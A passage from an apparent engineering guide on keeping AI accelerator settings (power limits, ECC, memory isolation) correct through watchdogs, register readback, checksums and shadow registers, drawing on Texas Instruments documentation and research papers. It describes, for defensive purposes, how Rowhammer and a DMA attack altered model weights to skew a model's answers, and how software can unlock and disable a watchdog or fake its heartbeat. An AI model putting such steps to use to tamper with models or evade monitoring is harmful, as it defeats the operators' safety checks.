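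The crashes also provide an indirect way to change other settings. A user who can force a GPU reset might clear the power limit without permission to change it. Lin and colleagues' GPUThor paper did not test this, but NVIDIA's documented behaviour implies that the limit would stay cleared unless something restores it after the reset.

There are also exceptions to the inventory's entry for ECC, which is listed as "Usually on" by default. Hu and colleagues report that ECC is off by default on workstation cards such as the A6000 because it takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by 3–10%. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. An engineer has to check the default for the exact model, and a cloud customer has to ask the provider.

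It is uncertain how much of this applies to the imagined server. The server uses MIG, which NVIDIA offers mainly on server GPUs with HBM, a different type of memory. The GPUBreach team knew of no Rowhammer attack on such GPUs and listed the effect of MIG on its attack as unknown. But Hu and colleagues cite research that found the Rowhammer weakness in HBM2 chips, so an assessor shouldn't treat HBM as proof of safety.

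### The Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026, Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that starts outside the host. According to CNN's report, carried by Scripps News, the attacker generally needs network access to a DPU or a management controller. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. The researchers altered a model's weights on an NVIDIA platform, which made the model assign a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model advised a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

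The attack required certain security protections to be off. CNN's report does not identify them, but an NVIDIA spokesperson said strong memory access protections can block the attack. The spokesperson also said the company "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of". Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, agreed that the attacks are fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks and saw no reason to doubt the results.

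NVIDIA's point about novelty is fair, but NVIDIA assumes that the protections are on. Eclypsium answered that how well these work depends on how operators configure and use them. The demonstration changed model data, not settings, so it is not evidence that anyone has altered a power limit this way. But it shows what could happen if a memory protection were silently lost. A processor that can rewrite model weights in the host's memory could presumably also rewrite a watchdog program or a reference copy stored there.

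### The map for the imagined server

A command to change the power limit normally goes from an administrator through the driver and the GPU's firmware to the register. Any script or management tool with administrator rights can use this route, and a watchdog that reads the limit would detect the change. Ordinary jobs can't use it unless an administrator runs them with full rights or has opened the function to users. The driver can also return the limit to 700 W without a command, either when it releases the GPU or after a reset.

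The server's maker would need to confirm whether the management controller can set GPU power limits and whether the new value appears in the readings on the host. If it does appear, the watchdog will find a changed limit with no matching command in the host's logs. A DPU, if the server has one, would not normally change the limit but might alter the driver's working data. If a technician replaces a board, the new GPU's limit will be 700 W until someone sets it. The server runs no virtual machines, so the list of routes has no entry for a hypervisor unless that changes.

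**Memory isolation** consists of several protections, which different people and software can change. Administrators, users with delegated rights and any tool that creates partitions for jobs can change MIG settings. A host-side watchdog can read the MIG mode and list the partitions.

Page tables separate the programs that share a GPU. The driver rewrites them constantly as programs request memory, so a watchdog has no fixed intended value to check them against. They are not strictly settings, but they are included here because Rowhammer attacks have corrupted them from an ordinary user's program. Checking the MIG mode would not reveal that kind of corruption.

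The IOMMU separates the GPUs from the host's memory. It is missing from the inventory because it is a host setting. An administrator or someone at the machine's keyboard can change it in the BIOS or in the operating system's startup options. On many servers, the management controller can also change BIOS settings. The engineer should add a row to the inventory with "On" as the intended value and "Often off" as the default, then check the setting after every BIOS update, since an update may restore the defaults.

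## Choosing an external watchdog and knowing what it misses

The map of writers is based on the assumption that the watchdog runs on the host and reads settings through the driver. Such a watchdog stops when the host stops, and anyone who controls the host can alter it. Engineers therefore often put a watchdog on separate hardware, where it can restart a frozen machine without the machine's help. But an external watchdog usually has no connection to the accelerator's registers. It receives only the signal that the monitored software sends, so its usefulness depends on what that signal proves.

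### Simple timeouts and windows

The simplest watchdog is a countdown timer. Each heartbeat from the monitored program restarts the count, and if the count reaches zero, the watchdog resets the processor or raises an alarm. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine* by an engineer at the chipmaker Renesas, explains that designers usually make the interval long enough for the longest uninterruptible task, plus a margin. The imagined server sends a heartbeat every second, so its watchdog might wait three seconds before acting.

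A watchdog that monitors heartbeats detects a complete hang, but a program may still send heartbeats when it is no longer doing its job. For example, a timer routine can keep sending them after the main program has got stuck.

A windowed watchdog also rejects heartbeats that come too early. In Compliance Magazine describes three time limits, one for early heartbeats, one for late heartbeats, and a final one at which the watchdog resets the system. Some designs count early and late heartbeats and act only after several. Suppose the imagined server's window runs from 0.8 to 1.2 seconds after the last heartbeat. A program caught in a short loop that sends a heartbeat every 10 milliseconds would keep a simple timer from ever expiring, but would fail the windowed check immediately.

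A window can also reveal a wrong clock setting, because a processor that runs 50% too fast sends its heartbeats early. This works only if the watchdog has its own clock and the program times its heartbeats by the processor's clock. It does not detect a wrong setting for the accelerator's clock, which has no effect on the heartbeat.

Narrow windows can cause trouble on healthy machines. In *Watchdog issues on AM62x custom board based on AM62x SK board*, a thread on Texas Instruments' support forum, a respondent tells a customer to apply a patch that stops Linux from sending its signal before the window opens. General-purpose operating systems don't keep exact time, so engineers tend to widen the window, which then catches fewer faults.

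### Questions and answers

A question-and-answer watchdog requires the processor to calculate something. Texas Instruments (2020) describes the procedure in the data sheet for the TPS6593-Q1, a power-management chip, which supplies a processor with its various voltages:

1. The watchdog puts a four-bit question in a register.
2. The processor reads the question and performs a fixed series of arithmetic operations on it, which gives a 32-bit answer.
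3. The processor splits the answer into four bytes and writes them back one at a time.
4. The watchdog checks the value, order and timing of the bytes.

A wrong byte counts as a bad event, as does a correct byte sent in the wrong order or time window. Bad events raise a fail counter and good ones lower it, so an occasional mistake causes no action. Texas Instruments gives the counter two thresholds. Suppose an engineer sets both to 3. When the counter reaches 4, the chip sends an interrupt and pulls an output pin low. A designer can use that pin to switch off something dangerous, such as a motor driver. When the counter reaches 7, exceeding the sum of the two thresholds, the chip resets the processor if the reset function is on.

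This type detects a processor that can no longer calculate correctly or that skips steps. It assumes that the answer comes from the same software and hardware as the work it is meant to protect. A four-bit question has only 16 possible values, so a programmer could store every answer in a small table, and the watchdog would no longer test the arithmetic. Even if the host calculates each answer, the watchdog does not check an accelerator's power limit.

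### Two devices that monitor each other

An ordinary watchdog can fail unnoticed. In a mutual watchdog, two devices monitor each other. *A heterogeneous many-core platform for experiments on scalable custom interconnects* (Ammendola, Biagioni and colleagues, 2012) describes one for a 16-node experimental cluster, in which each host is paired with a network processor.

Each device has a status register with a "valid" bit. The device writes its status at regular intervals and sets the bit to 1. Its partner reads the register less often and resets the bit to 0 after each reading. A working device always sets the bit back to 1 before the next reading, so a 0 means the device has stopped. The network processor's intervals can range from 1 millisecond to 65 seconds. If the host fails, the network processor reports this through neighbouring machines. If both fail, the neighbours detect the dead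 connections.

Ammendola and colleagues assume that both devices are less likely to fail together than either is to fail alone. This assumption is too weak, because it holds for almost any pair of devices. The design depends on joint failures being much rarer than single ones, which may not be the case if the devices share a power supply.

The registers can also carry temperature, voltage and power warnings, so they provide more information than a plain heartbeat. But each device reports its own status, and Ammendola and colleagues exclude arbitrary faults and sabotage. The host's monitoring software can also write to a register that masks chosen types of fault report. A wrong value there would suppress a warning while both valid bits still looked normal.

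The table below applies the four types to faults on the imagined server, with the mutual watchdog running between the host and a second device.

| Fault | Simple timeout | Windowed | Question-and-answer | Mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat program hangs | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Program runs far too fast | Misses | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Host processor miscalculates | Misses | Misses | Detects if the answer is affected | Only if the host reports it |
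| Watchdog device stops | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| Power limits return to 700 W | Misses | Misses | Misses | Only if the host reads and reports the limits |

### Where to put the watchdog

An In Compliance Magazine article recommends looking for anything the watchdog shares with the processor it monitors. Its example of a poor design is a watchdog on the same chip as the processor, sharing its clock, memory and power supply. A failure in any of these could stop both the processor and the watchdog. The article therefore recommends an independent clock, a reliable supply and a separate chip.

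| Place | Shared with the monitored processor | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chip | Often clock, memory and power | Cheap, and can restart a single core | May fail along with the processor |
| Power-management chip | The board's input power | Can reset the processor or cut its power | Receives only the messages that the processor sends |
| Safety microcontroller | Possibly the power supply | Engineers can program its checks and responses | Costs more and needs its own software |
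| Host software | Operating system, driver and processor | Can read accelerator settings through the driver | Stops with the host, and an administrator can alter it |

A safety microcontroller is a small processor that monitors a larger one. Unlike a fixed-function power chip, it could have its own connection to a sensor or settings register if the board's designer provides one.

Engineers can use watchdogs in more than one of these places. *In Compliance Magazine* describes a layered design in which each processor core has its own watchdog and a master watchdog sits on another chip. The core's watchdog can restart one stuck task, and the master acts if that fails. The article's example timeouts are 100 milliseconds for a stalled process and 500 milliseconds for a locked-up system.

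A sensible setup for the imagined server combines a host program that reads the settings with an external watchdog that detects when this program stops. The management controller could provide the watchdog if the server's maker supports it. On a small board with no management controller, a power-management chip or safety microcontroller could provide it instead.

### The watchdog settings on a TDA4VM board

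A watchdog also has settings, and someone can turn it off. Texas Instruments' power chips for its TDA4VM processor are a well-documented example. The TDA4VM is designed for driver-assistance systems and has a neural-network accelerator on the same chip as its ordinary processor cores.

One power design for this processor uses two versions of the TPS6594-Q1 power-management chip. They differ in their factory settings, and Texas Instruments (2021) lists the watchdog defaults:

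| Setting | Primary chip, TPS65941212-Q1 | Secondary chip, TPS65941111-Q1 |
|---|---|---|
| `WD_EN`, watchdog on or off | 1 (on) | 0 (off) |
| `WD_LONGWIN`, length of the start-up interval | 0xFF (772 seconds) | 0xFF (772 seconds) |

The difference is deliberate. Texas Instruments' *Achieving ASIL-B System Requirements* (2021) explains that the primary chip's question-and-answer watchdog is on by default and has its own communication channel to the processor. Texas Instruments' *Device Versions* (2021) recommends the newer version of the design for new products. That version has a different primary chip, but Texas Instruments' *Watchdog Settings* (2022) gives the same pair of defaults for it.

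An inventory entry that reads only "TPS6594-Q1 watchdog: on" would therefore raise a false alarm about the secondary chip. If an engineer responded by accepting either value, the inventory would no longer reveal a real loss on the primary chip. Each chip needs its own row under its full part number.

#### How the lock works

After a reset, the watchdog starts in what Texas Instruments calls the Long Window, an interval that gives the processor time to start up and configure the watchdog. During this interval, software can change the watchdog's mode, timing and thresholds, or turn it off. If the interval runs out first, the power chip resets the processor.

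On the TPS6594-Q1, the watchdog leaves the Long Window and locks most of its settings when the processor starts the first question-and-answer sequence (Texas Instruments, 2019). On the closely related TPS6593-Q1, the locked settings include the enable bit, mode, time windows, thresholds and reset function, according to Texas Instruments. A stray write from faulty software can't turn off the watchdog while these are locked.

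Two bits are missing from that list. One of them, `WD_RETURN_LONGWIN`, sends the watchdog back to the Long Window after the current sequence. The other, `WD_PWRHOLD`, keeps it there. Texas Instruments provides them so that engineers can reprogram the processor without triggering a reset. It follows that software on the monitored processor can remove the lock in three steps:

1. Set `WD_RETURN_LONGWIN` and finish the current sequence correctly.
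2. Wait for the watchdog to enter the Long Window, where its settings can be changed again. The fail counter also returns to zero.
3. Clear `WD_EN`, or set `WD_PWRHOLD` to hold the watchdog where it is.

The processor then continues without a working watchdog. The lock protects mainly against accidental writes, which are unlikely to complete all three steps. An attacker who controls the processor could complete them.

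#### When the enable bit reads 1 but nothing is monitoring

Reading `WD_EN` alone does not confirm that the watchdog is working. If a certain pin on the primary chip is high when the processor comes out of reset, the chip disables the watchdog by setting `WD_PWRHOLD`, without clearing `WD_EN`. According to Texas Instruments' *GPIO8 and Watchdog* (2020), which covers a related processor, developers typically tie this pin high. If a board goes into service with the pin still high, `WD_EN` can read 1 while the watchdog stays in the Long Window indefinitely.

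According to the TPS6593-Q1 data sheet, the Long Window timeout also stops operating if software shortens the window to less than the time already elapsed. For example, suppose a start-up script runs five minutes after a reset and shortens the window from 772 seconds to 60 to make the watchdog stricter. If the processor never began the first sequence, the watchdog would then wait forever.

People also turn this watchdog off on purpose. In *TDA4VM-Q1*, a thread on the company's forum, Cope asked for code to service the watchdog because a customer's board was resetting when the 13-minute default ran out. In another thread, *DRA821U-Q1*, a user of a related processor turned off the watchdog's reset function and still got a reset after about 13 minutes. That function controls resets caused by the fail counter, but the Long Window has a separate reset.

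Turning the watchdog off is the quickest way to stop such resets. *board*, Haller's change to the start-up software for a Phytec module with a different Texas Instruments processor, does this over the I2C bus, a simple connection between chips. Haller explains that the watchdog has been on by default since version 5 of the power chip's firmware and that the module has no switch to disable it. The fix is reasonable for a product that doesn't use the watchdog, but an assessor who read only the power chip's manual would expect the watchdog to be on.

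The inventory for a TDA4VM board could include these rows:

| Setting | Intended value | Locked during monitoring? | Consequence of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `WD_EN`, primary chip | 1 | Yes | No monitoring |
| `WD_EN`, secondary chip | 0 | Not in use | An unserviced watchdog may cause resets |
| `WD_MODE_SELECT`, primary chip | Question-and-answer | Yes | A simple pulse is enough to pass |
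| `WD_RST_EN`, primary chip | 1 | Yes | Repeated wrong answers do not cause a reset |
| `WD_PWRHOLD`, primary chip | 0 | Not on the published list | The watchdog stays in the Long Window |
| `WD_RETURN_LONGWIN`, primary chip | 0 after start-up | Not on the published list | The watchdog leaves monitoring and unlocks |
| Disable pin, primary chip | Low | Not a register | The watchdog never starts monitoring after a reset |
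| Error checking on the I2C channels | On | Check for the exact part | A corrupted message may go undetected |

The last row needs attention on every new board, because Texas Instruments leaves this error checking off by default and recommends turning it on at least 2 milliseconds before starting the watchdog.

### A proton test in which the monitors saw nothing wrong

A correctly configured watchdog can still miss a fault in an AI accelerator. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fault in detail. The researchers had a small computer board classify images while they exposed it to a proton beam, which can flip bits in chips.

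The board was an Avnet Ultra96-V2. Its main chip combines processor cores, which ran Linux, with programmable logic, whose circuits depend on the contents of a configuration memory. The team used this logic to build Tensil, an open-source neural-network accelerator. The model and its data were in 2 GB of separate memory without ECC. The accelerator ran ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on ten images from the standard CIFAR-10 collection, including dogs, ships and trucks but no birds.

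The test ran in blocks of 100 inferences, each classifying one image. At the start of each block, the software loaded the programmable logic, tested 10 MB of memory and sampled the power supplies. The 100 inferences then took about 2.3 seconds. Afterwards, the software sampled the power supplies again, recorded the results and reloaded the logic and the model. The team also monitored the kernel log, where Linux records errors, and checked whether the board responded over the network.

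The team launched 92 blocks, of which 83 finished. It could verify the outputs of only 62 because the records of the others were missing. The workload was interrupted seven times, and recovery required anything from a process restart to a power cycle. In two other cases, the workload produced wrong outputs without being interrupted. In one of these, a block finished with three wrong answers, but their order was lost.

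The other case happened under 58 MeV protons, the highest energy in the test. The first 61 answers in the block were correct, and the next 39 were all "bird".

| Indicator | When it was checked | Record for this block |
|---|---|---|
| Inference process | Continuously | Running, no error |
| Time between outputs | At every inference | The usual 23–24 milliseconds |
| Kernel log | Continuously | No related message |
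| Memory test | Once, before the inferences | Passed |
| Power supplies | Twice per block | Within the usual range |
| Corrected errors in on-chip memory | When software read the memory | Reports in nearby blocks, none traceable to this one |
| Predicted class against the correct one | At every inference | Outputs 62 to 100 wrong |

Only the last check, which the team had added for the experiment, revealed the fault. The memory test and kernel log had little chance of revealing it, because the test had finished before the fault took effect and the software that ran the accelerator did not send messages to the log. The process and output timing had a better chance, but they showed only that work was continuing.

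The board had no dedicated watchdog, so the experiment did not test one directly. A simple or windowed watchdog fed by the process or its output timing would have received normal signals throughout. A question-and-answer watchdog would probably have missed the fault too, since Linux and the processor cores were still working.

#### What the result means for settings

The test does not prove that a setting caused the wrong answers. Memon and colleagues list several possible causes, including a corrupted number in the model, a stuck part of the arithmetic circuits, and instructions that skipped some of the model's layers. They could not rule out corruption in the configuration path either. They did not read back the configuration memory, so they could not tell which of these had happened. The scheduled reload ended the run of wrong answers after about 0.9 seconds, but the next block failed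 to finish, so it is unclear whether the reload cleared the fault.

Two output events are too few to estimate a useful failure rate. The missing records make any estimate less reliable, because they were most common at the higher energies, where both events occurred. The checker also compared only the top-scoring class, so it would have missed any error that changed the scores but not which class scored highest.

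Earlier tests suggest that such errors are not unique to this board. Memon and colleagues summarise a neutron test by Sabogal and colleagues that used both a heartbeat and a checksum of each output. Among 75,527 runs of one accelerator design, 25 gave wrong outputs and one hung, so the heartbeat could have caught only one of the 26 failures. In the proton test, interruptions outnumbered output events by seven to two, so the share of failures that a heartbeat can catch depends on the system and the test method. Both experiments measured failures under a particle beam, not how often settings are lost in a data centre.

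### Making the heartbeat depend on a check

A heartbeat is better evidence if the program has to pass a check before sending it. On the imagined server, the program could repeat this cycle every second:

1. Read each accelerator's power limit, ECC mode, MIG mode and persistence mode, and compare them with the inventory.
2. Confirm that the latest known-answer inference passed. This is an inference on a fixed input whose correct output the engineer has already stored.
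3. Send the heartbeat if both checks passed and finished on time.
4. Otherwise, send nothing and log the failed check.

The code that sends the heartbeat should run only after the checks pass. If a separate part of the program sends it on a timer, the heartbeat can continue after the checks have crashed.

With this change, the return to 700 W would stop the heartbeat at the next check, and the watchdog would act within three seconds of the last heartbeat. Checks that run less often can take longer to catch a fault. If the known-answer inference runs once a minute, a fault that begins just after a pass can last about 63 seconds before the watchdog acts.

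The program also affects what it measures because, like any monitoring agent, it preserves the power limits while it keeps the accelerators open. If it opens and closes them every second with persistence mode off, the driver may have to initialise them each time, which can take longer than the one-second cycle. The scheme therefore needs persistence mode on to work reliably.

The two checks cover different faults. Memon and colleagues suggest periodic known-answer inputs to limit how long wrong outputs can continue, but did not test this. In the "bird" block, a picture of a dog after every ten ordinary inputs would have exposed the fault in about a quarter of a second. But the same picture would still produce the right answer with a 700 W power limit or with ECC off. Detecting those losses requires the settings check, which the next section describes.

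Timing a heavy calculation might reveal a lost power limit. Ujeniya and colleagues' measurements suggest that large matrix multiplications run about 20% faster at 700 W than at 500 W. A test that normally takes 10 seconds at 500 W would finish in about 8.3 seconds at 700 W, and a windowed watchdog could reject that result as too early. Nobody appears to have tried this, and running the test would take the accelerator away from useful work. Temperature and other jobs would also affect the timing, so the test is at best a backup for reading the limit directly.

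An automatic reset when the heartbeat stops makes sense for a frozen program, but a GPU reset returns the power limit to 700 W. If no start-up script restores 500 W, the check fails again and the server can reset repeatedly. For a settings mismatch, the watchdog should first stop new jobs or alert someone.

With a question-and-answer watchdog, the software's answer can depend on several checks. On a TDA4VM board, for example, the software could calculate the first answer byte only after checking the temperature limits, the second after checking memory protection, the third after checking the watchdog's own unlocked bits, and the last after running a known-answer inference. If any check fails or is skipped, the watchdog receives an incomplete answer.

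All of these designs depend on the software that does the checking. If an attacker has made the driver report false values, even an uncompromised checking program will send the heartbeat. An ordinary bug that returns a stored value instead of reading the hardware could have the same effect. An attacker who controls the checking program can make it send the heartbeat without taking the readings.

To catch settings that the hardware has lost but the software still reports as correct, the watchdog needs a reading that does not pass through that software, such as one from a separate power meter on the accelerator's supply. A safety microcontroller could require an answer calculated from both a random number and the current settings, which would stop the software from reusing an old reply. But the software could still calculate the correct answer from a stored copy of the intended settings, without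 reading the hardware.

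## Checking settings against a trusted copy

To check a setting, software compares a value from the hardware with a record of what the value should be. Either can be wrong. The driver may return a number from its own memory instead of reading the chip, or someone may have copied the record from a device that already had the wrong setting. A useful check needs a value read from the chip itself and a reference copy that the fault or attacker affecting the setting can't also change.

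### Reading a setting back after writing it

The first check comes immediately after a write, when software reads the register back and compares its value with the one written. This detects writes that never took effect. Texas Instruments (2023) recommends this check in the safety manual for its TMS320F2800157 family of microcontrollers. Reading the register back also tests the internal connections between the processor and the module that holds it.

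The company supplies a library of safety software for the TDA4VM, the driver-assistance processor. The library's guide, *Readback of Written Config and Periodic Readback of Static Config*, describes a function for this check, `SDL_<module>_verifyConfig`. The application configures a hardware module, then passes the same configuration to the function, which reports whether the hardware's settings match it. The VTM module monitors the chip's temperature, so an engineer could use the function to confirm that new temperature settings had reached the hardware.

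The script that sets the imagined server's power limits can request 500 W on each accelerator, read the limit back, and stop with an error if it gets any other number. For ECC mode and other settings that change only at a reboot, the script has to read the pending value immediately and the current value after the reboot.

### Repeating the check while the device runs

A setting that was correct at start-up may be wrong an hour later. Texas Instruments (2025) describes a periodic check of static configuration registers, which software sets once and which stay constant while the application runs. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, includes this method. The company's safety manual for its MSPM0L microcontrollers lists the registers to check in each module, including those that control the watchdogs and memory protection. An accelerator's power limit is static in this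 sense, unlike its power draw.

The TDA4VM library has a second function for the periodic check, `SDL_<module>_getStaticRegisters`. The application calls it once during setup and stores the result, then calls it again at intervals and compares each new result with the stored one. After any deliberate configuration change, the application has to replace the stored result.

This procedure takes its reference copy from the hardware it is meant to check, so if a register is already wrong during setup, every later comparison will pass. Suppose the imagined server's monitoring program worked this way and restarted at six in the morning, just after the driver had returned the limits to 700 W. It would store 700 W as the correct value and never raise an alarm. An engineer can avoid this by first calling `verifyConfig` with values from the inventory and storing the registers only if they match.

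Texas Instruments (2023) suggests extending the check to status flags that should stay constant, such as the one showing that the chip's clock generator is stable. Such a flag can reveal a problem even when the configuration bits look right. On the imagined server, the equivalent would be to read the persistence mode field and also confirm that the persistence daemon is still running.

The check also has to run where it can read the registers. On some microcontrollers, only the main processor can access the configuration registers of a built-in co-processor, so Texas Instruments requires the main processor to run that check. A program on a GPU server has more limited access, since it can usually read only what the driver exposes.

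#### Choosing the registers

A chip maker's documentation may not list the registers that need checking. In *TDA4VM*, a question on Texas Instruments' support forum, a customer noted that four of the chip's processor subsystems need periodic readback to reach 90% diagnostic coverage (the share of dangerous faults that the checks detect). The customer couldn't find the relevant registers in the safety manual or the technical reference manual, so the software engineers didn't know which ones to monitor.

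The inventory can start with every register where losing the value would remove a protection. This covers the losses that matter most, but it doesn't prove 90% coverage, which also depends on faults in registers unrelated to protections.

#### The checking loop

The following pseudocode checks every setting on every device:

```
for each device in reference_copy:
    for each setting in device:
        value, ok = read_hardware(device.uuid, setting.address)

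        if not ok:
            record(now, device.uuid, setting.name, "could not read")
            alarm(device, setting)
            continue

        changed = (value XOR setting.expected) AND setting.mask
        record(now, device.uuid, setting.name, value,
               reference_copy.version, changed)

        if changed != 0:
            alarm(device, setting)
```

A failed reading raises an alarm, just as a wrong value does. The record includes successful checks too, so an investigator can find the last time each setting was right.

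The mask handles registers that mix settings with bits that change in normal use, such as counters. XOR gives a 1 wherever two bits differ, and AND then keeps only the positions where the mask has a 1. Suppose a register's upper four bits are settings and its lower four are a counter:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 1011 0000 |
| Value read | 1010 0110 |
| XOR of the two | 0001 0110 |
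| Mask | 1111 0000 |
| Result after AND | 0001 0000 |

The counter has advanced, which is normal, and the mask removes that difference. The remaining 1 shows that a setting has changed. A mask that checks too many bits causes false alarms, and one that checks too few hides real losses, so the mask needs the same protection as the expected value.

The function `read_hardware` is the hardest part to get right on a GPU, because the driver may return a cached value instead of the one in the hardware. AMD's Linux driver, for example, kept a user's power limit in its cache after the computer suspended, so a program that read the cache could have found the right number even if the hardware held a different one. An engineer can check where a value comes from by reading the driver's source code, if it is public, or by asking the maker. They can also change the setting by a route that bypasses the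 driver, if the hardware has one, and see whether the reading changes.

### Checksums over groups of registers

Comparing hundreds of registers one at a time is slow and needs a full copy of the expected values. A checksum condenses the values into one short number. Texas Instruments' MSPM0L manual suggests calculating a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) over the static registers once, storing it, and recalculating it periodically. If the numbers differ, at least one register has changed. The checksum does not show which one, so the software has to compare the registers individually to find it. The software also has to mask out changing bits before each calculation, or the checksum will differ every time.

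#### A worked example

A CRC treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using XOR in place of subtraction, and keeps the remainder as the checksum. Because the division uses XOR, each bit position in the data has its own fixed pattern, and the checksum is the XOR of the patterns for all positions that hold a 1.

The table below encodes some of the imagined server's settings in eight bits and uses a four-bit CRC with the divisor 10011. The last four of the eight settings bits add up to the power limit. Real CRCs are longer and often add steps such as inverting the result.

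| Setting | Bit | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ECC on | 1 | 1110 |
| MIG on | 1 | 0111 |
| Persistence mode on | 1 | 1010 |
| Debug lock closed | 1 | 0101 |
| 800 W | 0 | 1011 |
| 400 W | 1 | 1100 |
| 200 W | 0 | 0110 |
| 100 W | 1 | 0011 |

The six patterns with a 1 beside them combine to 1001, the reference checksum. If the power limit returns to 700 W, the 200 W bit becomes 1. Its pattern, 0110, changes the checksum to 1111, and the check fails. Flipping any other single bit would also change the checksum, because none of the patterns is 0000.

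Larger changes can cancel out in the checksum. If the debug lock opens and the power limit rises to 600 W, the lock bit, the 200 W bit and the 100 W bit all flip. Their patterns, 0101, 0110 and 0011, combine to 0000, so the checksum stays at 1001 and the check passes even though two settings are wrong. Of the 255 possible wrong values for these eight bits, 15 have the same checksum as the right one.

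A longer checksum makes accidental matches much rarer. A 32-bit CRC also detects any single flipped bit, and it misses a large random change with a probability of about 2⁻³², or one in 4.3 billion. At that length, an accidental match is far less likely than someone having left a register off the list.

#### Where the expected checksum comes from

Three power-management chips from Texas Instruments calculate checksums in hardware, and they differ mainly in where the expected value comes from.

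The TPS6594-Q1, which powers the TDA4VM, has a circuit that continuously calculates a 16-bit CRC over its static registers. It compares the result with a value in the chip's non-volatile memory, and a mismatch forces an orderly shutdown. Texas Instruments warns that the calculation assumes every reserved bit is 0. A driver that writes a 1 to a reserved bit will therefore shut down a board that has no fault.

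On the sister chip TPS6593-Q1, software can change some registers during operation, so a fixed checksum would not work for them. According to Texas Instruments, the chip instead keeps an 8-bit CRC for each group of 128 bits. When software writes to a group, the chip first checks that the old contents still match the old checksum, then calculates a new checksum that includes the new value. Between writes, it checks the groups in rotation.

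The checksum detects a bit that flips by accident, but it misses a wrong value written in the ordinary way, because each write also updates the checksum. This appears to apply to the watchdog's enable bit, since software can change it during the start-up interval. If so, the checksum remains valid after a program turns off the watchdog.

The older TPS65381-Q1 uses a signature that the microcontroller stores in a register called `SAFETY_CFG_CRC`, according to Texas Instruments (2012). This signature is an ordinary checksum with no secret key. The chip also has write protection for its safety registers.

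| Registers | Source of the expected checksum | Accidental bit flip | Wrong value written by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPS6594-Q1, static | Non-volatile memory in the chip | Detects | Detects |
| TPS6593-Q1, changeable | Recalculated at every write | Detects | Misses |
| TPS65381-Q1, safety | Stored by the microcontroller | Detects | Detects, unless the software also stores a new checksum |

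The checksum circuit has its own enable bit, `REG_CRC_EN`, which belongs in the inventory. The bit is in the register `GENERAL_REG_1`, and Texas Instruments (2022) lists it as on by default in the TPS6594-Q1 version for a related processor, the DRA821U. For a TDA4VM power design, Texas Instruments (2022) states that software cannot change this register over I2C after start-up, so an accidental write is unlikely to turn the check off.

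#### Checksums on NVIDIA GPUs

NVIDIA GPUs also have checksums for their stored configuration. A Python interface from NVIDIA includes a function, `validate`, that reads the board's non-volatile memory (the InfoROM) and verifies its checksums. The interface also has a field, `configuration_checksum`, that returns a checksum of the configuration stored there.

Passing `validate` means the memory is not corrupted, but an administrator may still have set the stored ECC mode to off. Comparing `configuration_checksum` with a value recorded after an approved setup might reveal that change. NVIDIA doesn't list which settings the checksum covers, so an engineer should turn ECC off on a test machine and see whether the checksum changes.

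A corrupted InfoROM can itself remove a protection. GPUs keep a list of faulty memory pages that they have retired from use. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle the infoROM Error?* explains that when the health check fails, the driver stops relying on some of the InfoROM's contents, and pages due for retirement may stay in use. Huawei Cloud still tells customers to do nothing if their services are unaffected. That advice is too lax for safety-relevant work, since a GPU can run normally for a long time before a faulty page causes harm.

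### Duplicate registers

A checksum circuit takes time to read all the registers. Hardware can compare two copies of a single register much faster, but a plain duplicate accepts any ordinary write, including a wrong one.

OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, uses a stricter version called a shadow register. OpenTitan's *Line Coverage for Instance*, a test report that includes the hardware source code, describes how it works:

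1. Software writes the value once, and the hardware holds it in a staging register.
2. Software writes the value again. If there is no mismatch, the hardware updates the register and its shadow copy.
3. The shadow copy holds the opposite of every bit, so a disturbance that forces all the bits in both copies to 0 or 1 causes a mismatch.
4. If the stored copies ever disagree, the hardware refuses further updates until a reset.

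According to Vogel, in *[reggen] Integrate shadow register primitive*, a designer can request this type of register with one keyword, and the register signals errors to the rest of the hardware.

With the double write, one stray write does not change the setting, which is an advantage over a plain duplicate. The double write does not help when a driver restores a factory default, because a driver written for this hardware would perform both writes. The rule can also cause problems inside the chip. Chen, in *[reggen] Disallow internal shadow registers from hardware write*, noted that updates from other hardware also had to arrive twice. He considered this odd and disabled the combination of double writes and hardware updates until someone had a use for it.

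Comparing duplicates cannot detect a wrong value that comes from an earlier circuit, because both copies receive it. *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (Tanaka, Uezono and colleagues, 2025) instead describes small added circuits that monitor the order of events inside a design. If a correct operation always produces events A, B and C in that order, A followed directly by C indicates a fault. The team injected bit flips into the control registers and inputs of four designs, one of which performed a neural-network convolution. The monitors caught 48% to 100% of the resulting failures and in most cases increased chip area by at most about 10%.

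The control registers in those tests direct an operation while it runs. Losing a power limit would not change the order of events, so this method adds little for most settings in the imagined server's inventory. It might help with a setting that directs the computation itself.

### Scrubbing the configuration memory of an FPGA

Some accelerators run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), the same kind of programmable logic that Memon and colleagues used in their proton test. A flipped bit in the FPGA's configuration memory can rewire a circuit or change what it calculates, but it may have no effect if the design doesn't use that part of the chip.

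Scrubbing means repeatedly reading the configuration memory and correcting any errors. *Fast SEU Detection and Recovery in FPGA-Based AI Accelerators* (Cora, Vacca and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to find the errors. One is to add a scrubbing circuit supplied by AMD to the design. It takes 13 to 25 milliseconds to detect an error, depending on the chip, and limits the clock to 100 MHz. The other is to read back the whole memory and compare it with a reference copy. This needs no extra circuit but can take several seconds to detect and correct an error.

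Cora and colleagues consider even 13 milliseconds too slow for real-time neural networks, which is a demanding standard. The board in the proton test took about 23 milliseconds per image, so a scrubber that took about 13 milliseconds would let through one or two wrong answers instead of the 39 that Memon and colleagues recorded, provided the fault was in the configuration memory. Even a fast scrubber corrects only the memory, so the software has to discard or redo any results the faulty circuit has already produced.

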